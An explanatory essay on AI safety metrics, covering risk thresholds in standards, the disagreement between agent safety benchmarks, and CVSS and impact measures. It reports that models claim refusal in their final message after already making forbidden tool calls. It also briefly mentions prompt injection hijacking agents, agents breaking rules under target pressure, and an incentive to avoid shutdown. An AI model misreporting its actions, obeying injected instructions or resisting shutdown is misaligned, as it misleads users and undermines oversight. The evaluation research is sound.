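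This leaves providers a lot of freedom. Suppose one provider of diagnostic software accepts a serious error in one patient per 10,000, and another accepts one per million. Both have set an objective criterion, so a hospital that knew only that they met this requirement could not tell that the first product carries 100 times the risk. The draft limits this freedom with an instruction to consider the *state of the art*, meaning what experts currently accept as good practice. If most products made one serious error per million patients, the first provider would struggle to defend its criterion. But there may be no established practice for a new kind of AI system.

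Setting a limit is harder still for fundamental rights. An engineer can set a tolerated number of brake failures per hour, but few people would accept a tolerated number of unlawful refusals of welfare benefits, even if everyone knew that no system could avoid them all.

DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that the German standards body opened a draft of the text to public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. A related standard, EN 18286 on quality management for AI, is further along. The European Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had listed it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

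People outside the standards bodies may see little of how these standards are written. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent. Transparency matters because even a standard without numerical limits determines which harms count and who sets the limits for them.

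### Who should decide for AI

A committee of British MPs holds instead that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first of which is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds".

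One of its reasons is that nothing currently guarantees action if the UK's AI Security Institute judges a model too dangerous and the company disagrees. The institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. The same problem would arise if companies set their own thresholds, because the company that profits from releasing a model would also decide how much risk others must accept.

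The committee also observes that the most advanced AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes. This makes integrity levels hard to assign, because the procedure starts with a list of what the system does. A car's headlights have one job, which engineers can grade for unlit roads and for city streets. If a general-purpose model drafts prescriptions in one department and canteen menus in another, an engineer can grade each use but not the model as a whole. A government could still set limits for particular uses, or for dangers that arise in almost any use, such as a model helping people make biological weapons.

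### A common unit of failure

A universal safety metric might have the same formula, ranking, amount or threshold in every domain. Industrial practice gives good support for a shared formula, provided that "formula" means a procedure of grading severity, estimating probability and comparing the two with a limit. Industries with very different machines and histories all rely on this procedure.

The second claim holds at best within an industry, where a higher safety level usually means that a failure would be worse. In cars, it may also mean that the dangerous situation is more common. Between industries, a higher level may only reflect a different frontier or a different rule about backups.

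IEC 61508 comes close to the third claim, but for failures rather than harm. SIL 3 corresponds to about one failure in ten million hours, whether in an oil refinery or on a railway. The standard accounts for what that failure does to people only through severity categories that each project writes for itself, so two SIL 3 functions can represent quite different amounts of harm.

Practice neither supports nor refutes the fourth claim. A common limit on harm could require different limits on failure. To hold the two imaginary fleets to 7.5 deaths a year each, the aircraft would need a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour and the cars a rate of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Someone who believes in a universal threshold would still have to explain why 7.5 deaths a year is the right limit for both, and neither ISO 14971 nor the draft standard for AI sets such a number.

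## What happens when safety scores are carried to a new setting

Only an experiment can show whether a safety score from one setting predicts harm in another, even when standards make every industry follow the same procedure. Researchers have to score the same systems in both settings, since otherwise different scores may only reflect different systems. They also need to measure how well the two sets of scores agree and to check the scores against an independent measure of harm, such as recorded injuries and losses or the judgement of people who know the work.

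Even if a safety metric ranks assistants the same way in two settings, the ranking can be wrong in both unless it is checked against the harm done in each. For example, one assistant might delete a few allergy notes at a hospital and a few deposit records at a bank, while another deletes hundreds of old menus at the hospital and hundreds of duplicate receipts at the bank. A count of deleted records would rate the first assistant as safer in both places, although it did more harm.

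### Twelve models on four tests

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, surveyed 40 benchmarks, only two of which give more weight to more severe failures. On the others, an agent that sends a needless notification can lose as many points as one that transfers $10,000 to the wrong account. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody has validated the results against records of real incidents.

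They then compared twelve models on four of the benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests.
- **AgentDojo** and **InjecAgent** test whether instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as an email, can hijack it. Researchers call this prompt injection.
- **ODCV-Bench** tests whether an agent under pressure to meet a target breaks legal, ethical or safety rules.

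To measure agreement they used *Kendall's W*. Suppose $m$ tests each rank $n$ models. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. If there are no ties,

$$W = \frac{12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2 (n^3 - n)}.$$

If two tests rank three models in the same order, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and $W = 1$. If the orders are opposite, every sum is 4 and $W = 0$. Unrelated rankings usually give a $W$ above 0, because some models will do well on several tests by luck. For $m$ tests with unrelated rankings, the average $W$ is $1/m$, or 0.25 for four tests.

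Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the benchmarks' safety rankings at $W = 0.10$ ($p = 0.94$), so random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. $W$ is below 0.25 because some of the rankings ran in opposite directions. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the safest on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against them succeeded. Li and colleagues conclude that different benchmarks can lead to contradictory judgements about which model is safe.

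### A column that may be upside down

Those AgentDojo figures are hard to believe. The same three models had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of attack. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for one version of the benchmark, reports success rates of 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o, both much older models. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, most of them newer, and found that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded on the first attempt no more than 2.2% of the time.

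Li and colleagues' column of 100% figures may be reversed. AgentDojo's "security" score measures whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but Inspect Evals describes the same score as the attack success rate, so it could easily be read the wrong way round. Li and colleagues defend the figures by noting that the results are consistent across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but they would be just as consistent if the column were reversed.

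The scores in their table give a $W$ of about 0.19 after a correction for ties, slightly above the published figure. With the AgentDojo column reversed, $W$ rises to about 0.56, which random rankings would reach only once or twice in a hundred tries. Much of that agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the ranked models on all four tests. Without it, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the other three tests give a $W$ of 0.48, where 0.33 is expected by chance. With ten models, luck could easily explain that difference. So the study doesn't establish whether safety rankings are related across tests.

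### Too few models, or different risks?

Even if the column is correct, a low $W$ may reflect too little data rather than a failure of safety to generalise. Only eleven models had results on all four benchmarks, and ten of those tied at 0% on InjecAgent. Each model attempted 50 tasks on AgentHarm, so the 95% confidence intervals for failure rates of 4% (1% to 13%) and 12% (6% to 24%) overlap.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small sample of models can mislead. The researchers compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide whether each record is unsafe. With seven models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless records was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When the researchers drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a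 quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative.

Another explanation is that the tests measure different risks. A bank clerk who would never steal may still fall for a forged letter. An honesty test that fails to predict this is not therefore invalid. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues did not expect their benchmarks to agree. The scores they published for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm give a $W$ of about 0.37 across the 18 models, barely above the chance value of 0.33. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that the rankings of 26 small language models varied across five safety suites.

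If safety scores disagree because the tests measure different risks, tests of the same behaviour should agree better, and some do. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful prompts. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models, although the uncertainty interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97. Li and colleagues compared AgentDojo's results across simulated banking, travel, office and team-chat workplaces. Kendall's tau between workplaces ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, which means that, ignoring ties, about 88% to 96% of model pairs were in the same order in any two workplaces. Reversing the whole column of AgentDojo scores would not change this result.

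This is a successful transfer between settings, but an easy one, because the tests used the same kind of attack in every workplace. *On Task, Off Track* kept the AgentDojo workplaces but changed the attack so that the attacker's aim resembled the user's task. When the attacker aimed to make the agent do the task incorrectly, first attempts succeeded 3.4% to 16.4% of the time. A low score against one attack did not carry over to another, even in the same setting.

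### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers often test whether a model refuses harmful requests in writing and then deploy it as an agent that uses tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether the written refusal predicts what the agent does. The study gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Users asked for things the rules forbade. A program recorded whether the model refused in its final message and whether it had tried to make a forbidden tool call. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including some with legitimate requests as controls.

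All six models sometimes refused in writing after attempting the forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. Under those instructions, the share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the instructions encouraged the model to use its tools, the share was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2. A written refusal was therefore much better evidence of restraint from some models than from others. The program examined the final message, so some models may have decided to refuse only after looking at the data, by which time they had already made the forbidden call.

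A safety score for tool use may not carry over to a setting that requires more tool calls. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80% across models. Claude scored highest, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share ranged only from 11% to 24%. A hospital that needs an assistant to look things up all day could therefore find Claude's advantage much smaller than it was across all runs.

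Models ranked fairly similarly across the six fields. The published scores under neutral instructions give a $W$ of about 0.67, compared with 0.17 expected by chance, but it falls to 0.42 without Claude, which came first in every field. The scores themselves were much less consistent. On average, models avoided forbidden calls in 56% of runs in employment but only 20% in education. A rule that accepted any model scoring above 45% would accept five of the six models in employment and only one in education. This gap may come from how hard each test was, because the fields had different tools and different definitions of a forbidden call, based on rules such as US privacy laws for patients and students. The scores also don't measure whether a failure in education does as much damage as one in employment.

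### One wrong altitude

These comparisons have no independent criterion of harm. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on air traffic control, came closer to having one. The team presented it on 24 October at EMNLP, a language processing conference, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*.

Five air traffic controllers labelled 500 instructions to pilots, marking items such as the aircraft's callsign, its altitude and the runway. Eight models then had to extract the same information. The usual measure for this task, the F1 score, gives every item equal weight, so a wrong altitude lowers the score no more than a wrong radio frequency.

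To find out which mistakes matter, the researchers asked 40 controllers to rate how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of item, from 0 to 10. Thirty of the controllers were from China, five from Singapore and five from India. Callsign, altitude and runway all averaged about 8.8, while frequency averaged 3.9 and speed 2.6. The researchers turned these ratings into weights $w_i$ and scored each answer by

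$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \ln(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the model got item $i$ right and 0 if it didn't, and $\epsilon = 0.00001$ prevents the logarithm of zero. This is a weighted geometric mean, so a single mistake pulls down the whole score.

For example, a controller tells an aircraft to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower on a given frequency. The weights are 1.0 for the callsign, 0.8 for the heading, 0.4 for the frequency and 0.2 for the name of the control unit. A model that misses only the frequency gets 0.83 under an ordinary weighted average and 0.15 under the geometric score. A model that misses only the heading gets 0.67 and 0.02.

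GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models, with 0.737 on the F1 measure but 0.541 on the new one. Qwen3-8B fell from 0.308 to 0.109. On the F1 measure that Chang and colleagues describe, a wrong runway lowers the score, but no more than any other mistake does. Voss, by contrast, writes that models could score a perfect 1.0 on semantic accuracy and still get a runway or altitude wrong. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a model left the callsign out of an instruction to climb, so nobody could tell which aircraft should climb. It scored 0.889 on F1 and 0.01 on the new measure.

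Controllers rated whether 200 of the models' answers preserved the meaning of the instruction, with five controllers rating each answer. These ratings, used as the criterion, correlated at 0.44 with F1, 0.59 with the ordinary weighted average and 0.68 with the geometric score. They are opinions about written answers, not records of accidents, but they show that the geometric score is closer than the other two to what controllers consider acceptable.

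The controllers' weights made little difference to the comparison between models. With equal weights in the geometric formula, GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.541 to 0.530, and all eight models kept their order. Even F1 ranked the models in almost the same order as the new measure, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. A buyer choosing the best of the eight would have picked GPT-5.4 under either measure, but would have got a much more favorable impression from F1 of whether it was good enough.

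A score may also fail to carry over between two tasks in the same control tower. Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller. Chang and colleagues asked some of the models to judge how dangerous the mistakes were in 1,000 of these readbacks. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had scored almost the same on the extraction task (0.338 and 0.343), but GPT-4o mini underestimated the danger in 45.9% of the readbacks, compared with 4.9% for Qwen-Plus.

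### What has to change in the new setting

Chang and colleagues suggest that other fields could keep their formula and replace its inputs. In medicine, for example, experts would give high weights to the drug, the dose and whether the patient has an allergy. This remains a proposal, since they report no scores outside air traffic control. A score can fail in a new setting because of its formula, its inputs or its threshold.

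R-Judge's main score has a formula that travels badly. It is the F1 score for spotting unsafe records, which combines the share of flagged records that really are unsafe with the share of unsafe records that the model flags. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge $\pi$ is 0.527, so this useless program scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. In a hospital where only one record in ten is unsafe, the same program would behave the same way but score 0.18, about a quarter as much. A different formula would fix this, but better weights or a new pass mark would not. For example, the average of the program's accuracy on safe records and on unsafe ones is 0.5 in both places.

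A safety score's inputs may not suit a new setting even if its formula is sound. A weight for runways doesn't apply in a pharmacy, so somebody has to ask pharmacists what should replace it. Even when two settings share a list of items, the weights may differ for a few of them, as the Japanese and global weights for a lost toe did.

A threshold can fail even if the score ranks cases correctly. Barrios and Barrios (2026) examined this in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, using 14 models that can interpret images. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B ranks the two scenes correctly, giving the first an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the second 26.9%. But it labels a scene unsafe only above 50%, so it calls both safe.

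When the 14 models are ordered by how well they rank scenes, the agreement across six benchmarks ($W$) is about 0.63, against 0.17 expected by chance. Part of this agreement probably reflects general ability, since the two models with the lowest average scores are also among the smallest. Finding a threshold that works everywhere was harder. Barrios and Barrios tried using the average score of a batch of scenes as the threshold, which doesn't require knowing which scenes are dangerous. On the benchmark with the trains, this typically recovered 66% of the accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold when half the scenes were unsafe, but only 31% when one in ten was. When dangerous scenes are rare, the average falls among the scores of the safe scenes, so the model raises too many false alarms. A threshold that suits a balanced test can therefore be wrong for a workplace where danger is unusual.

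Averaging over settings can hide this kind of failure. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) used one method to score 20 models in ten areas of safety, which are kinds of harm rather than fields of use such as medicine and banking. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe answers to more than half of the prompts about privacy and impersonation. A company that required an average of 80% would accept all six, even for a job that mostly involved handling private data.

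### Testing a general measure in real domains

The experiments on general measures were much further from real workplaces. Researchers tested relative reachability, attainable utility and individual power in gridworlds and the game SafeLife, where they defined good behaviour themselves. None of these experiments compared a measure's scores with people's judgements of harm in several real domains, so they can't show whether a score of 0.5 is as bad in a hospital as in a bank.

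A study could begin with logs of what AI agents did in a hospital, a bank and a software company. Researchers would calculate how much each action reduced reachability, and people who knew each workplace would rate the harm without seeing the scores. If higher scores went with worse ratings in all three places, the measure would rank harm correctly within each one. Some raters would also have to compare actions from different workplaces, such as a missing allergy note and a bounced rent payment, to test whether equal scores meant equal harm.

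## Measures with a common form and local inputs

A metric can use the same formula everywhere while each setting supplies some of the inputs. Computer security has used such a metric for about twenty years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws, such as one that lets a stranger read a database, on a scale from 0 to 10.

### One flaw in two organisations

Version 4 of CVSS starts with a *base score*, which is meant to hold wherever people use the software. It combines eleven ratings. Five describe how hard the attack is, for example whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs a password. The other six describe how far an attacker could read data, alter it or block access to it, both in the flawed program and in systems connected to it.

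The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), a specification owned by the non-profit organisation FIRST, gives the threat and environmental ratings worst-case defaults, which users can replace. The *threat* rating records whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The *environmental* ratings record how much the data matters to the user's organisation and how that organisation's setup changes the base ratings.

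Suppose a record-keeping program has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read, change or delete every record without a password. A hospital keeps prescriptions in the program, and a catering firm keeps its menus there. Attackers are already using the flaw, so the threat rating stays at its worst-case default. The version 4 formula gives these scores:

| Ratings included | Hospital | Catering firm |
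|---|---:|---:|
| Base ratings only | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Importance of the records (high at the hospital, low at the firm) | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| Local circumstances as well (altered prescriptions can injure patients; only the firm's office network can reach its program) | 10.0 | 7.3 |

The environmental ratings move the two organisations' scores apart in the right direction. But rating the menus as unimportant lowers the firm's score by only 0.4, and the firewall accounts for most of the reduction. The fixed part of the formula therefore limits how much local information can change the result. It also contains value judgements, because FIRST derived the scores from experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

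Many organisations never make the adjustments. Only 55% of the 196 CVSS users surveyed in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) used the optional adjustments at work. In README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*, Christopher Turner, an adviser to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, calls relying on the base ratings alone "simply incorrect".

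### How consistently people score

Wunder and colleagues tested version 3.1, in which users had to judge whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. Users split about 60–40 on this question for each of five common flaws. They also disagreed about whether just visiting an infected web page counts as an action by the victim. It does under FIRST's guidance, but only 58% of users counted it.

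Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 moved to a different severity band. Experience made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the documentation did better.

Version 4 replaced the question about other components with separate ratings of the damage to them. There is little evidence yet on whether this change makes people's scores more consistent. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents, using the version 4 base ratings and ten AI-specific factors. Two raters put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement.

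Organisations disagree as well. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the National Vulnerability Database with the companies and other bodies that publish their own version 3.1 scores. Up to January 2025, 48% of these bodies typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight base ratings. For later flaws the share was 16%, perhaps because the bodies had begun to write fuller descriptions. (Both figures count a flaw as agreed if the database gave no rival score.)

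Some of the disagreement is legitimate. One supplier may ship an operating system with a protective feature switched on, which makes a flaw harder to exploit than in the original software, so the supplier gives the flaw a lower score. A local fact therefore affects a score that was supposed to be the same everywhere. Such differences also make the scores harder to transfer. When Zhang and colleagues tested a program that predicts ratings from written descriptions, its accuracy on one rating fell by about 40% for flaws scored by one of the other bodies.

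### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found signs of exploitation for only 6.4% of 192,035 published flaws. A security team that can fix only some flaws would like the base score to identify the ones attackers exploit.

The CVSS base score predicts exploitation poorly. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 flaws published in 2025 and selected the 5% with the highest version 3 base scores 30 days after publication. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws were added to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The selection included 5 of those 40, compared with an average of 2 for a random selection of the same size. Selecting 5% by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability of exploitation, captured 16. For early 2026, the base score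 captured 4 of 11 exploited flaws and EPSS captured 3, too few to favour either system.

Ties explain part of the base score's weakness. In the 2025 selection, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, chosen by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of the 40.

In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) examined 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which attackers had exploited. Twelve of the 13 had a base score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600. Fewer than 20% of the flaws on the government's list had reached an EPSS predicted probability of 50% before they were added to it.

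FIRST presents CVSS as a measure of severity rather than risk, so its failure to predict attacks doesn't show that it measures severity badly. A flaw could allow severe damage even if no one ever exploits it. To test how well CVSS measures severity, researchers would need records of how much damage each exploited flaw did, and Koscinski and colleagues note that no comprehensive collection of such records exists.

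### Weights in an impact measure

Impact measures can leave room for local inputs in a similar way. Lindner and colleagues write a general formula that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\bigl(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ runs over a list of goals, $V_x$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $x$ from a given state, $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the baseline. The function $f$ determines whether only losses count or gains too. Local information most naturally enters through the weight $w_x$. If all goals have equal weight, the formula requires no information about what people value. A hospital could instead give a large weight to every goal that depends on accurate charts.

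According to Lindner and colleagues, a designer has to choose a baseline, a way to measure deviation from it, and the strength of the penalty, as well as the weights.

They discuss a difficulty with the baseline that Filan also raised. Almost any activity can eventually change the weather, so every action seems to have an enormous effect when compared with a single imagined future in which the agent did nothing. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead, so that changes that could have happened by chance anyway largely cancel out. They also found a drawback in the proposal to reward an agent for every step on which a rescued vase is whole. An agent that keeps collecting rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

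The deviation measure has to separate bad changes from good ones, so that it doesn't discourage a chemical plant's control system from capturing carbon dioxide at no cost.

The strength of the penalty acts as an exchange rate, for example between kilograms of waste and units of reward. Krakovna advises starting with a high penalty and lowering it gradually. This can fail if the useful range is narrow, as Lindner and colleagues warn it may be, because one step down may then take the agent straight from doing nothing to dangerous behaviour.

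### Reading the weights off the world

Finding the weights by asking people about every object in a building would take a long time. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed inferring them from how people have already arranged the place. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been taking care not to break it.

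Their method describes a person's preferences by a list of weights $\theta$ on features such as the number of broken vases. It then looks for the weights that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, adding up all the histories that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of breaking it each time. If Alice didn't care, the vase would have survived all ten crossings with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. If she cared and always walked round it, it would certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about 1,000 times as probable if she cares as if she doesn't.

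The inference assumes that the room looks as it does because someone with preferences has been acting in it and could have changed what the robot now sees. In one of the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues used, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing about her preference and walked through the vase. A robot using relative reachability, which doesn't use Alice's history, left the vase intact. The robot making the inference also avoided the vase when it assumed that Alice could have started from anywhere, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase.

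In another gridworld, the inferred weights did better than relative reachability. A toy train ran on batteries, and Alice had already used one. The robot with the inferred weights inferred that she wanted the train running and put in the next battery, although its instructions mentioned only reaching a door. The robot with relative reachability let the train stop, because that measure penalised using up the battery.

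The researchers gave the robot the list of features and the rules of each gridworld. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later replaced these with learned models and reproduced skills in a physics simulator from a single observed state.

The assumption can fail for records too. If hospital staff regularly clear out old files but have kept every allergy note, an assistant can infer that the notes matter. But if the software never deletes anything, old canteen menus survive just as long, so a record's survival isn't evidence that it matters. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people need but didn't put there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

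### Scoring the deleted record

One weighted formula can measure the harm from all three deletions from the beginning (an allergy note, a file under version control and a line in a bank's ledger). It covers three goals of the affected people: staying healthy, having their money when they need it, and getting their work done. It counts only losses, compared with leaving the record alone. The invented inputs below are expected losses in percentage points, so a 2% chance of a fatal reaction to penicillin counts as a loss of 2 points of health.

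| Deleted record | Health | Money | Work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Allergy note | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| File under version control | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ledger line | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Multiplying each loss by its weight and adding up gives the scores:

| Weights (health, money, work) | Allergy note | File | Ledger line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| 10, 3, 1 | 23 | 1 | 35 |
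| 1, 1, 10 | 32 | 10 | 60 |

The file comes last in every row, and would under any positive weights, because its loss is no greater than either of the others on any goal and smaller on at least one. The order of the other two depends on the weights. If money and work are each weighted 1, the allergy note becomes the worse loss when health is weighted above 6.

A ranking that stays the same under every choice of weights can still change if the facts change. If the programmer had turned version control off and the assistant had deleted the only copy of the file, the loss of work would have been 40 points instead of 1, and the file would have come first in all four rows.

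### A floor under the local measures

With equal weights, a 2% risk of killing a patient scores a third as much as a late rent payment. A universal floor, a rule against extreme harms that no local weights can override, could prevent such results. Each setting would use its own measure for everything the rule doesn't cover. Reversibility labels have a similar override, since a tool call with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them.

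The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses something like a floor in its own scheme for ranking software flaws. According to Koscinski and colleagues, a flaw that could do irreversible harm to the public gets a "high" impact rating however little it affects the organisation's work. But a flaw that threatens an essential function also gets a "high" rating, even if it does minimal harm to the public. The rating is only one of four inputs to a decision about how soon to act, so it does not forbid anything.

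A floor that did forbid actions would have to account for risky medical treatment. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance of dying from it. A rule against any action that might kill someone would forbid the operation. A rule against raising anyone's overall risk of death would allow both the operation and treatment B from the earlier comparison, which lowers a patient's overall risk of death but kills some patients who would have recovered without it. A floor meant to protect those patients would need a stricter rule.

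Rescues are a problem for the second rule. Four volunteers put to sea to save three sailors, each of whom has a 90% chance of drowning. Each volunteer accepts a 1% risk of death that they wouldn't face on shore, so the rule forbids the rescue. A rule that counted expected deaths across the whole group would allow it, because expected deaths fall from 2.7 to 0.04 if the crew reaches the sailors in time. But that rule would also allow a surgeon to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save three patients.

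Consent separates the rescue from the killing. A workable floor might be that nobody's risk of death may rise by more than a small amount without their agreement. This allows the operation and the rescue, and it forbids the organ theft and the deletion of the allergy note, whatever weights the hospital uses. The floor permits small increases because even driving to work puts pedestrians at a slight risk they never agreed to.

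People in many countries could probably accept that sentence, but applying it requires local decisions. Somebody has to set the small amount, a kind of number that the standards for medical devices and AI leave to the provider. Somebody also has to decide who may consent to strong pain relief for an unconscious, dying patient, and legal systems differ on that.

### Universal in name only?

A critic may object that the formula is not really universal if every setting can choose its own weights. The hospital and the bank could each choose weights that produce the ranking they want and still claim to use the same measure. One user surveyed by Wunder and colleagues described CVSS as a "veneer of objectivity" over whatever opinion the scorer already held.

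With the weighted formula, nobody can rank the recoverable file above the other two records as long as the weights are positive and the list of goals is fixed. This no longer holds if each setting can also add goals. A software firm could add "keeping the project's history unbroken" and enter a loss of 50 points for the file, which would then come first in all but the last row. A shared form therefore restricts people much more if they also share the list of goals, or at least agree on it before they know what they will be scoring.

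Defenders of a common form can also point out that it shows where people disagree. Suppose the hospital uses the weights 10, 1, 1 and the bank uses 10, 3, 1. Both score the allergy note at 23, and their scores for the ledger line differ only because the bank gives money three times as much weight. They may never agree on how much weight money should get, but they no longer need to argue about health or the facts.

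CVSS has the same advantage, because a full result lists every rating beside the score. Zhang and colleagues could therefore see that four organisations rating a flaw in runC, a program that isolates other programs from one another, disagreed only on how complex the attack was and what access the attacker needed. Another user in the 2023 survey liked CVSS "for the questions it asks" but disliked the scoring.

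The list of ratings can also reveal when someone has decided on a score first and then picked ratings to produce it. One user in that survey thought a weakness deserved a low score and got one by "arbitrarily selecting" the rating for attacks that require physical access to the machine. A colleague who saw only the final score would have had no reason to doubt it, but with the full list they could have asked why an attacker would need physical access.
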